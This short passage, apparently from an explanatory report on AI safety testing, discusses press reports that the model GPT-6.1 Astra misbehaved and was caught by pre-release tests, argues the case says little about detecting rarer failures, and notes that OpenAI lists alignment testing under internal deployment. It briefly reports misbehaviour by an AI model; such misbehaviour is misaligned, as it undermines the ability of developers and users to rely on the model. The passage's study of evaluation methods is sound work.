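The press reports don't include how often GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved. The problems were common enough for tests to find, so the case provides little evidence about how well the same tests would detect a rarer failure. Testing before release can also happen after people have started using the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists alignment testing under internal deployment, the stage at which the company's own staff use a model.
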